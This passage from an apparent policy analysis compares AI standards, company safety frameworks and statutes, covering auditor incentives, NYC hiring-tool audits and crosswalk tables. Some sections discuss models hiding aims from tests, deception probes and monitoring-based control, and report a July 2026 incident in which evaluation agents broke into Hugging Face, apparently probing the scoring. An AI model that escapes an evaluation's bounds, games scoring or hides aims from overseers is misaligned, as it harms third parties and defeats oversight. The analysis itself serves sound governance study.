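The accord partly overlaps with the state laws and reaches more of the industry. Public commitments by chief executives can also help employees argue for more safety spending. But if a company dismissed its external auditor, the accord would give nobody the right to challenge the decision in court. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that falsely claimed to follow its framework would risk a penalty, even if a small one.

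The accord could still acquire some legal force indirectly. If a developer copies the accord's promise to use an external auditor into its SB 53 framework, California can enforce that promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy policies as deception. It could try to apply the same reasoning to an advertisement that falsely claims compliance with the accord, although it would have to show that the claim misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

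### Enforceable expertise or law written by industry

The best argument for giving voluntary texts legal force is that it makes detailed rules written by experts enforceable. Article 17(1) of the AI Act covers testing in a few lines. EN 18286 can explain what records a company should keep, when it should repeat a test and what to do after a failure, and a committee can revise those instructions without amending the law. The same applies to company frameworks. No legislature could have written Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but California can require developers to follow the thresholds they publish.

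These methods also let companies choose whether to follow a standard. Larkfield can prove its compliance without EN 18286, and an authority can still show that the standard falls short of the Act.

Critics can answer that the choice to depart from a cited standard is often theoretical. Designing an alternative costs more and gives less legal protection, so most companies will follow the standard. An authority with a small staff will rarely challenge a company that did, so the standards committee's interpretation of the law can become the only one that matters in practice. Many committee members work for companies that have to comply with the result.

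This objection is weaker for EN 18286 than for the standards still to come, because a quality management standard mostly describes procedures. The accuracy standard will be much more sensitive, because the Commission has requested specifications that ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy" and, where justified, metrics and suitably defined levels for particular kinds of system. For credit scoring, such a level would influence how many creditworthy people may be refused a loan. The European Ombudsman's request for more transparency matters most for decisions like where to set that level.

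The EU has some protection against a standards committee that favours industry, because the Commission can refuse to cite its work and consumer groups take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent step, so the developer chooses the substance of its framework and the state enforces it without first deciding whether it is good enough. The charge that industry is writing the law therefore applies much more strongly to these American laws than to the European standard.

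Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard for frameworks. For example, New York's new office could publish a list of the features that make a framework checkable, such as a measurable threshold, a named decision-maker and a stated response to a failed test, and report which developers' frameworks lack them. Legislators could later require those features. Developers would object that some dangers can't yet be measured, and Anthropic's ambiguous test results showed that this is true of parts of biology. In those cases a regulator could accept a written explanation of why no measure exists, but a developer would find it harder to give that explanation for every promise in its framework.

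## What the evidence under each regime can prove

Legal force determines what happens to a company that breaks a rule, but somebody still has to find out whether it did, and how hard that is depends on what the company claims. The table lists the five kinds of claim that come up under standards, company frameworks and statutes, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who collects that evidence |
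|---|---|---|
| A procedure exists | The written procedure, and staff who can explain it | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers; providers under the AI Act; anyone who reads the frameworks that SB 53 makes developers publish |
| Staff followed the procedure | Samples of records, ideally records the company can't edit | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers; AIUC-1's auditors; notified bodies, mostly for biometrics |
| A system meets a measured bound | Tests on realistic cases, with a margin of error, and results after release | Mostly the provider, under the AI Act; companies that run AI Verify; AIUC for agents |
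| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Failure by skilled testers who tried hard to bring the ability out | Developers, under their frameworks and Article 55 of the AI Act; evaluators such as METR, by agreement |
| A model has no hidden aim | Nothing known settles it; tests, the model's internals and its training history can make it more or less likely | Nobody routinely, though some developers and evaluators look for signs |

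A visitor to Northmoor, the fictional company with the refund agent, could confirm in a morning that it has a refund procedure. Confirming that staff followed it takes longer, because an auditor sees only a sample of records and Northmoor wrote most of them.

A measured bound is a statement such as "the ranking tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants". Tests can support it well if the test cases resemble the real ones, and finding such cases takes most of the effort. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that screens new customers. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test set of English names would not have revealed the fault.

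Tuan and Sanyal then compared ways of generating test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios derived from a formal description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the legal requirements on their list, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around typical users. Even with the better method, an agent could pass every scenario while more than half of the requirements went untested.

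Capabilities are harder to assess because one success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failures quite proves that it lacks one. Suppose 20 novices try a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, or as many as 140 successes if 1,000 people tried. The calculation also assumes that the novices tried as hard as a real attacker would. Anthropic wasn't alone in adding safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a good policy wherever a safeguard exists, because nobody then has to prove whether the model has the capability.

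A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues but that its behaviour in tests does not reveal. For example, the language model behind Northmoor's agent might treat all products alike in tests but steer customers towards its developer's products once it is in use.

### The audit-gap argument

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have begun to ask for proof about hidden properties that tests can't supply. Both work at Lexsi Labs, and their article, from May 2026, is a position paper, so it makes a case instead of reporting an experiment. The argument has four steps:

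1. Laws and other governance texts since 2019 increasingly require evidence that models have no hidden objectives, resist the early stages of a loss of control, and have limited catastrophic capabilities.
2. The evidence those texts accept is mostly behavioural evidence and the developer's own documents.
3. A model that hides a property during tests can leave the same record as a model that never had it.
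4. Behavioural evidence therefore can't establish that the property is absent, however well the testers do their work.

The "audit gap" is the difference between the access a text's evidence depends on and the access independent checkers have. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that tests are good enough for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability.

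The third step correctly describes what can happen, but that possibility alone doesn't establish the fourth. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%. If a model with such an aim would always pass the tests, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. If the tests would expose such a model half the time, one pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and five independent passes lower it to about 0.3%. Tests of one model are rarely independent, though, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

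The disagreement is about how often a model would succeed in hiding an aim from auditors. Nobody can measure this directly, because successful concealment goes undetected. Researchers can get partial evidence by planting an aim in a model and checking whether auditors find it.

### How they rate 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu rate 21 texts by whether an independent evaluator could check the claims they involve. Green means evaluators can do so routinely, amber means they could if developers gave them richer access under contract, and red means the check needs access nobody has deployed at scale. Sixteen texts are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify and its accompanying framework are rated together as between green and amber, and a UN resolution has no rating.

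The red entries are California's SB 53, SB 1047 (the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024), and a group of AI Act articles on human oversight, providers' duties and conformity assessment. SB 53 and Singapore's scheme are two of the seven main cases. The other five are all amber: Article 55 of the AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's AI governance guidelines, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. Singapore's scheme does best because its toolkit mostly covers properties that tests can settle, such as robustness and bias.

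These ratings deserve less weight than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. Their appendix mentions four red rows, but the table has three, apparently because the appendix counts SB 1047 twice. SB 53 and Article 55 have identical entries for the access their evidence assumes, yet one is red and the other amber. They show that changing the five most debatable ratings wouldn't make any text fully green, but this follows largely from their assumption that the texts demand proof of absence, which is the point in dispute.

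SB 53 does not require a developer to show that a model has no hidden objectives, although Seth and Sankarapu list this among the claims it requires. Besides publishing and following its framework, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so the developer has to address the subject, but it could comply by reporting honestly that its tests were inconclusive. SB 53 has no compulsory outside audit or shutdown requirement, as Seth and Sankarapu say, but it does include civil penalties, which they say were dropped from SB 1047.

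This weakens the first step of the argument. SB 53 mostly requires developers to have a procedure for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and evidence can establish both. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many regulators deliberately ask for accountable procedures rather than proof of outcomes, but they think the legal texts still overstate what the procedures deliver. SB 53 doesn't, and it even forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The danger is more that other people will infer too much from compliance. An investor who hears that a developer complied with California's law on catastrophic risk may conclude that its model is safe.

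Seth and Sankarapu's first recommendation, that legal texts should state what tests and documents can establish, would help with this and take very little effort.

### Safety cases, deeper access and immature methods

Critics can reply that regulators don't need certainty and can rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu reject the comparison with aircraft and medical devices because engineers know fairly well how those fail, and physics and chemistry limit the conditions they operate in. Advanced AI models don't have comparable limits yet.

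Their argument works against a safety case that relies on the model having no hidden aim, but is less effective against one that assumes it has one. A developer can argue that even a model with a hidden aim couldn't do serious harm, because its permissions are narrow and monitoring software checks its actions. Researchers can test this by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitoring catches it. This gives a measurable limit on how often the controls fail, instead of a claim about the model that can't be proved, but the limit holds only if the real model is no better at evading the controls than the test version. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but say that they address a different question from whether the model has a hidden aim. A regulator who cares mainly about harm should probably prefer a safety case based on controls, because evidence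 can test it.

Deeper access for evaluators might also close the gap, and results so far are encouraging. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, several teams looked for an aim that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals clearly outperformed a team without access to the data. Another experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

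These rates are less impressive when deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. A probe is therefore more useful for choosing which responses to investigate than for deciding whether a model is honest.

Seth and Sankarapu say that current law doesn't give independent verifiers the access these methods need. That is mostly right, but the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and lets it demand technical access, including to source code. It is unclear whether the Commission will use these powers to examine a model's internals.

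The objection they take most seriously is that methods for reading a model's internals could create the same false confidence as tests. A model represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a probe may detect a pattern that merely accompanies deception. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe. Several studies they cite found that sparse autoencoders, a well-known technique for separating a model's concepts, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

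They therefore propose a voluntary pilot that requires three kinds of evidence for each claim:

- a probe that predicts the relevant behaviour from the activations;
- an experiment that alters parts of the model's internal processing to see whether the behaviour changes;
- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

An independent checker would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment, against minimum scores fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the check failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller versions of the second experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They don't think the full set is feasible yet for the largest models, which worry legislators most.

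Three methods that agree provide stronger evidence than one, but all three could miss the same thing if nobody knows what a hidden aim looks like inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments could start narrowing those claims without waiting for the pilot.

### Who pays the auditor

Even when evidence can settle a claim, the checker has to want to find out whether it is true. Companies usually choose and pay the firms that certify them, and the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in India.

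Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired the auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently reporting numbers they hadn't measured. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples.

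The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
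- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Under the new one, false passes were 80% less likely. The difference remained within firms that worked under both systems, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

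Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. An AI certifier in Europe may well be more honest than an underpaid pollution auditor in Gujarat. Still, Gujarat's old system failed despite its rules on rotation and bans, which is a reason to doubt that similar rules are enough for AI.

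None of the main AI regimes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to advise their clients on AI management, but the client still picks the certifier. A manufacturer that needs a notified body also picks its own. Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work, but a certifier that knows it is being observed will be more careful, whereas the colleges in Gujarat made return visits without warning. METR refuses payment, so developers can't influence it through fees, but a developer that dislikes its conclusions can stop inviting it.

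Repeat checks could be cheap for AI because a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, without having to wait for similar conditions as it would with a chimney. But the check also needs a definite limit to compare the result with, as there was in Gujarat.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires audits of products like Northmoor's ranking tool. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

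The main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The employer may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

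For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues, in *Local Law 144* (2023), argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, but the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

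*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and two employers could use the same software but only one have to audit it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

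The AI Act handles this slightly better, since a provider that claims an exemption for a listed use has to register the claim.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied the audits that employers and vendors did publish. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, but they released their data and code. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. More seriously, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all those applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants. Some audits used test data instead of real applications, and a few of those used randomly generated scores, which can't reveal anything about a real tool.

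Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost more than the maximum fine for a single continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. An employer with a bad result can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and not publish the result.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners during the law's first six months. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and heard that employers and software vendors were reluctant to hand over data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants repeat business can make each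 of these choices in the client's favour.

The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out audits under the law, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.) DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential breaches in a review of 32 companies, and the city's agency had found one.

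Defenders of the law can fairly say that nobody outside these companies saw such figures before 2023, and that the first law of its kind was bound to have gaps. But the law kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited party hires the auditor, and it left out the legal limit and repeat measurements that made the Gujarat reform possible.

### The July 2026 incident under each regime

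In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows which checks work when something has gone wrong at a leading developer. The table lists the duties that could have applied.

| Regime | Relevant duty | Was it used? | What the public learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Investigate failures and correct their causes, if a certificate's scope includes evaluations | Not known | Nothing |
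| OpenAI's safety framework | Safeguards during development; outside review when OpenAI thinks it warranted | Yes; OpenAI and two outside groups published reports | The scale of the incident and its probable motive |
| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, if this was one | Not known | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Not known | Nothing |
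| New York's RAISE Act | None; not yet in force | No | Nothing |

The public first learned of the incident on 16 July, when Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in. No auditor, regulator or certifier had found it first. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The testing duty was being carried out at the time, since the agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation was meant to measure what they could do in a controlled setting, but it showed that they could attack a real company outside it. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a model would never do this. A developer that had run the same evaluation without incident would have learned much less about whether its agents were safe.

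Reporting duties probably led to some reports, but outsiders can't confirm this. SB 53 defines incidents narrowly and may not have covered this one. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, but those aren't public either. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. That duty might not extend to a model the company hadn't yet released in Europe. In any case, the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August.

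Outside review revealed the most, although no law required it. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each published a report. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Based on what the agents did and wrote, it also concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. METR was studying a known event with plenty of records, yet it could conclude only what seemed likely about the agents' aims. A reviewer who has to decide before release whether a model has a hidden aim has far less evidence.

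METR could investigate because OpenAI agreed. The later inquiries, including one by US Senator Josh Hawley, rely on general powers that don't come from AI standards or safety frameworks. From January 2027, California must publish summaries of the incident reports it receives, but the law requires them to be anonymised, so they may never show whether OpenAI filed a report.

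## Where the three kinds of rules conflict

The break-in at Hugging Face was serious in the ordinary sense, but it may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. The rules conflict partly because standards, company frameworks and statutes use "risk" to mean different things.

### Four meanings of risk

| | What counts as risk | Whose loss counts | Who decides when it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
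| ISO/IEC 42001 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | The organisation, which must also consider individuals and society | The organisation's managers |
| NIST AI RMF | The likelihood of an event and the size of its consequences, judged in context | Anyone the system affects | The organisation |
| EU AI Act | The probability of harm combined with its severity, for health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly the people affected | Legislators, who list the high-risk uses |
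| Company safety frameworks | Severe harm that a model's capabilities could make possible | The public | The developer |

ISO and IEC describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". A company that starts from its objectives can count gains as well as losses. If CV-sorting software saves a company €30,000 a year in staff time and the company expects it to cause complaints costing €2,000, the company may reasonably see the software as an opportunity. Under the AI Act, the savings don't reduce the risk, because only harm counts towards it.

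The EU's definition comes from the same standards bodies, however. ISO and IEC also publish Guide 51, on safety, and the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) notes that the Act's definition matches the one in that guide. ISO uses the broad definition for running organisations and the narrow one for making products safe, and the EU decided to regulate high-risk AI like a product.

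The AI Act uses lists to determine a system's class. Its definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, matters afterwards, when the provider has to manage the system's risks. A system can therefore be in the high-risk class and have a low measured risk.

A museum that hires four guards a year from about 60 applicants might use software to rank them, with a manager still reading every application. The software would be high-risk under the AI Act. A NIST-style assessment would probably find a modest risk, because the manager can catch most errors. The museum's own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001 would probably allow the software, and it would fall far below any model developer's capability thresholds.

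A company's framework can also rate a model's risk higher than the law rates a particular use of it. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity, but when a florist uses Astra to write product descriptions, the Act leaves that system almost unregulated. The Act's duties for the model itself fall on OpenAI.

Dhiman recommends recording all the verdicts side by side instead of combining them, and never letting a favourable internal measurement override the legal class. This is the right approach because averaging "high" and "low" would suggest that the museum's software has a medium set of legal duties, which does not exist.

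### An office agent that starts ranking applicants

Deskford, a fictional software company, launches an office agent in 2028, after the AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses have begun to apply. The agent runs on a language model that Deskford rents from a large developer, and it reads files, drafts emails and fills in spreadsheets. Varney, a fictional haulage company, buys it to write minutes and plan deliveries. Varney's HR manager then gives the agent 400 applications for a depot manager's job and asks for the best 20.

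An AI agent that ranks job applicants by profiling them is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, because ranking applicants is a listed use and no exemption is available for systems that profile people. Someone must therefore be its provider, even if nobody has written any new software.

Deskford's sales material largely determines which company has the provider's duties. If Deskford advertised the agent for "any office task" and didn't consistently rule out hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would make the agent high-risk from its launch, and Deskford should have assessed it before selling it. If Deskford did rule out hiring, Varney took on a provider's duties when it changed the agent's purpose to hiring. Varney would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for software whose inner workings it has never seen. Deskford wouldn't have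 to help, because it had clearly said that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system, so Varney's only realistic option would be to stop using it for hiring.

Varney could argue that it never changed the agent's purpose, because the provider sets that purpose and a customer who ignores the instructions hasn't rewritten them. If a court agreed, the agent would stay outside the high-risk class and nobody would owe the high-risk duties. But the Act says that a deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose, and that rule would have little effect if using the system in a new way didn't count as changing its purpose. A court would probably reject Varney's argument, though a case based on one typed request is about the weakest an authority could bring.

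| Text | Who has to act | What the resulting documents would contain about hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The model developer | Nothing, because ranking applicants crosses no capability threshold |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The model developer | The model's abilities and limits, and the uses the developer accepts |
| ISO/IEC 42001, if Deskford is certified | Deskford | The risks of the uses Deskford planned for, if the agent is in scope |
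| NIST AI RMF, if Varney follows it | Varney | An assessment of the hiring use, if HR reports it |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Deskford or Varney as provider; Varney as deployer | Test results, instructions and a declaration of conformity; Varney's logs and its notices to applicants |

The first four rows could all be in order without anyone having checked whether the agent ranks applicants fairly. The last row would require that check, but Deskford and Varney can each say the other is responsible for it.

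Public authorities can make the same mistake. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI is usually one component of a larger system, so its risk depends on how people interpret and act on its output. Someone therefore has to combine general evidence about the AI with evidence about the sector. They warn that digital and sector authorities may each assume that the other is responsible for a particular control. In Varney's case, the AI Act authority might leave hiring to the labour inspectorate, which might consider the agent the AI Act authority's responsibility.

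Varney could check the agent in an afternoon by giving it the same 400 applications twice, in a different order. If six of the 20 names changed, nearly a third of the shortlist would depend on chance. Bisconti and Galisai similarly want standards to treat reproducibility as stable results under controlled changes rather than identical outputs. The check wouldn't reveal a consistent bias, though, such as always marking down people who had taken time off to raise children.

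Varney should bear most of the responsibility, since only it knew about the new use before it began. But Deskford could have prevented the problem more easily, because its software could recognise a request to rank applicants and refuse it. An exclusion in the instructions should carry less legal weight if the product performs the excluded task without a warning. The model developer should bear the least responsibility. It can restrict hiring uses in its contract with Deskford, but it may never see what Varney's staff ask for.

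Even if Deskford had done everything properly, the law would still leave a smaller gap. The AI Act's duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit scoring and some insurance systems. It doesn't cover a private employer such as Varney. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but if Varney ran a management system under it with hiring in its scope, the standard would require Varney to assess how the agent affects individuals.

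### Tables that match one text to another

Deskford would probably try to save work with a mapping table, or crosswalk, which lists the clauses of one text beside the matching clauses of another. There is a good case for these tables. The law firm CMS notes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft of EN 18286 includes tables linking it to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so most organisations can adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them. Bisconti and Galisai also want European standards to import international clauses where possible, which would reduce conflicts for global companies.

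A row in such a table is sound if evidence of compliance with one clause would also satisfy whoever checks the other. At least two rows pass this test.

NIST published a table that matches its AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One entry in the framework's Govern function calls for procedures that set the amount of risk management according to the organisation's risk tolerance. The table matches this entry to the ISO/IEC clauses on assessing and treating risk. Both texts are voluntary, concern the organisation's own procedures and let it set its own risk tolerance, so one well-written procedure can serve for both.

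The second is about records of failures. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, a draft standard from October 2025, requires a provider to keep evidence of each failure to meet a requirement, how it responded, and whether the correction worked. According to a note in the draft, the wording is identical to clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. Deskford could use one form for both standards if it also covered breaches of the AI Act.

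The draft's own table omits this match. It compares whole chapters and lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for chapter 9, even though that chapter contains the identical wording. A company that relied on the table would duplicate a procedure it already had.

The draft's table also contains a match that could mislead readers. It pairs chapter 6 of the draft, "Planning", with chapter 6 of ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same title but includes the assessment of AI risks. The draft's chapter covers only risks to the quality management system itself, such as a shortage of trained staff. A note warns readers not to confuse these with the risks of the AI system, which chapter 8 covers.

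Dhiman's own table has a related problem. It puts the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 in the same row as the risk management system in Article 9 of the AI Act. The row is a useful guide to where each text deals with risk, but one assessment is not enough for both, for reasons explained by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC).

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief that doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's official position, says that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, while the AI Act protects individuals. The brief therefore concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though the standard contains some relevant clauses. Slides that the JRC presented with the European Commission that year also objected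 that the international standards focus more on organisations than on products, contain too much guidance and too few requirements, and leave technical gaps. A text that only gives guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, so the NIST framework can't support one in its present form.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment that considers individuals, which weakens the JRC's general description, but the row in the table is still wrong. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Deskford's managers can accept a remaining risk that meets their own criteria. Article 9 requires a provider to remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and then inform users. It also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand. Signing an acceptance of the risk doesn't replace any of these steps.

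The standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. In 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The proposal for a European risk management standard, on the website of the UK standards body BSI, called for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, to be compared with Article 9 so that the new standard could fill the gaps. The resulting text, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft.

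International standards are a better starting point in other areas. In an earlier JRC study, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that these standards already partly covered the Act's requirements. The 2024 brief suggests building on a planned ISO/IEC classification of transparency information, existing general rules for conformity assessment, and some information security controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Experts can reuse a lot of this material if they check each clause against the Act's purpose.

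The other row that fails concerns incidents. Dhiman matches the AI Act's rules on monitoring and incident reporting to clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which cover evaluation and improvement. Suppose Deskford is the provider of a high-risk agent and discovers that the agent has been rejecting applicants with foreign surnames. Under clause 10, Deskford investigates, fixes the fault and files a record. The Act requires much of the same work, but Deskford could do all of it and still break the law, because the Act also sets a deadline for reporting a serious incident to a public authority, which the standard does not.

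Dhiman says the matches between clauses are many-to-many, and he does not claim that a row proves compliance. He calls it a category error with liability consequences to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. A salesperson at Deskford would make this error by sending an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in answer to a customer's question about the AI Act.

Annex ZA of the draft EN 18286, which links the standard to the Act, is a better model because it has a column for limits. According to one entry, the draft covers the risk management part of Article 17 only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Bisconti and Galisai write that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check such annexes, and that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely. Vendors' tables rarely face a comparable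 check. A buyer could first check whether a vendor's table lists what each match leaves out.

### When obeying one rule breaks another

Companies often use "conflict" to complain about several different problems with AI rules. Two rules conflict if a company can't obey both. If the company can obey both by doing similar work twice, the problem is duplication. If neither rule makes anyone act, as might happen with Varney's shortlist, the problem is a gap. A voluntary text can't create a conflict by itself, because the company can stop following it unless a law or contract requires compliance.

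Duplication is common but can mostly be fixed. Dhiman proposes a single register of controls that links each piece of evidence to every text it applies to. The AI Act helps a little by letting providers combine their risk management with procedures that other EU laws require. Three possible conflicts are harder to judge.

The duty to disclose can conflict with the need for secrecy, but SB 53 and the AI Act let developers satisfy both. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, although publishing some details could help thieves or weapon-makers. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Under the AI Act, providers give their technical documentation to authorities, which must keep it confidential.

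Outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. This seriously reduces public scrutiny, but Anthropic didn't have to break any rule for it to happen.

Rules could conflict directly where governments are involved. If a US agency classified the results of a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the European Commission demanded those results under the AI Act, the developer would have to disobey one of them. This case is hypothetical but plausible, since Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks from its models.

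A company can amend its safety framework whenever it likes, and SB 53 requires it to follow only the version in force, so the freedom to amend doesn't conflict with the duty to comply. If a developer released a model on Monday without a safeguard its framework required, and removed the requirement on Friday, it would have been in breach for four days. If it had amended the framework first and published its reasons on time, it would have complied with that duty.

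This makes SB 53 weak but easy to obey. Other rules can also limit a developer's freedom to amend its framework. A developer that stopped evaluating its most capable models for systemic risk might comply with SB 53 by explaining the change, but it would break Article 55 of the AI Act, whatever its framework said. If a bank's contract with the developer included the old framework, the developer would also have to keep the old promise to that bank. Because all these duties apply at once, the developer has to meet the strictest one.

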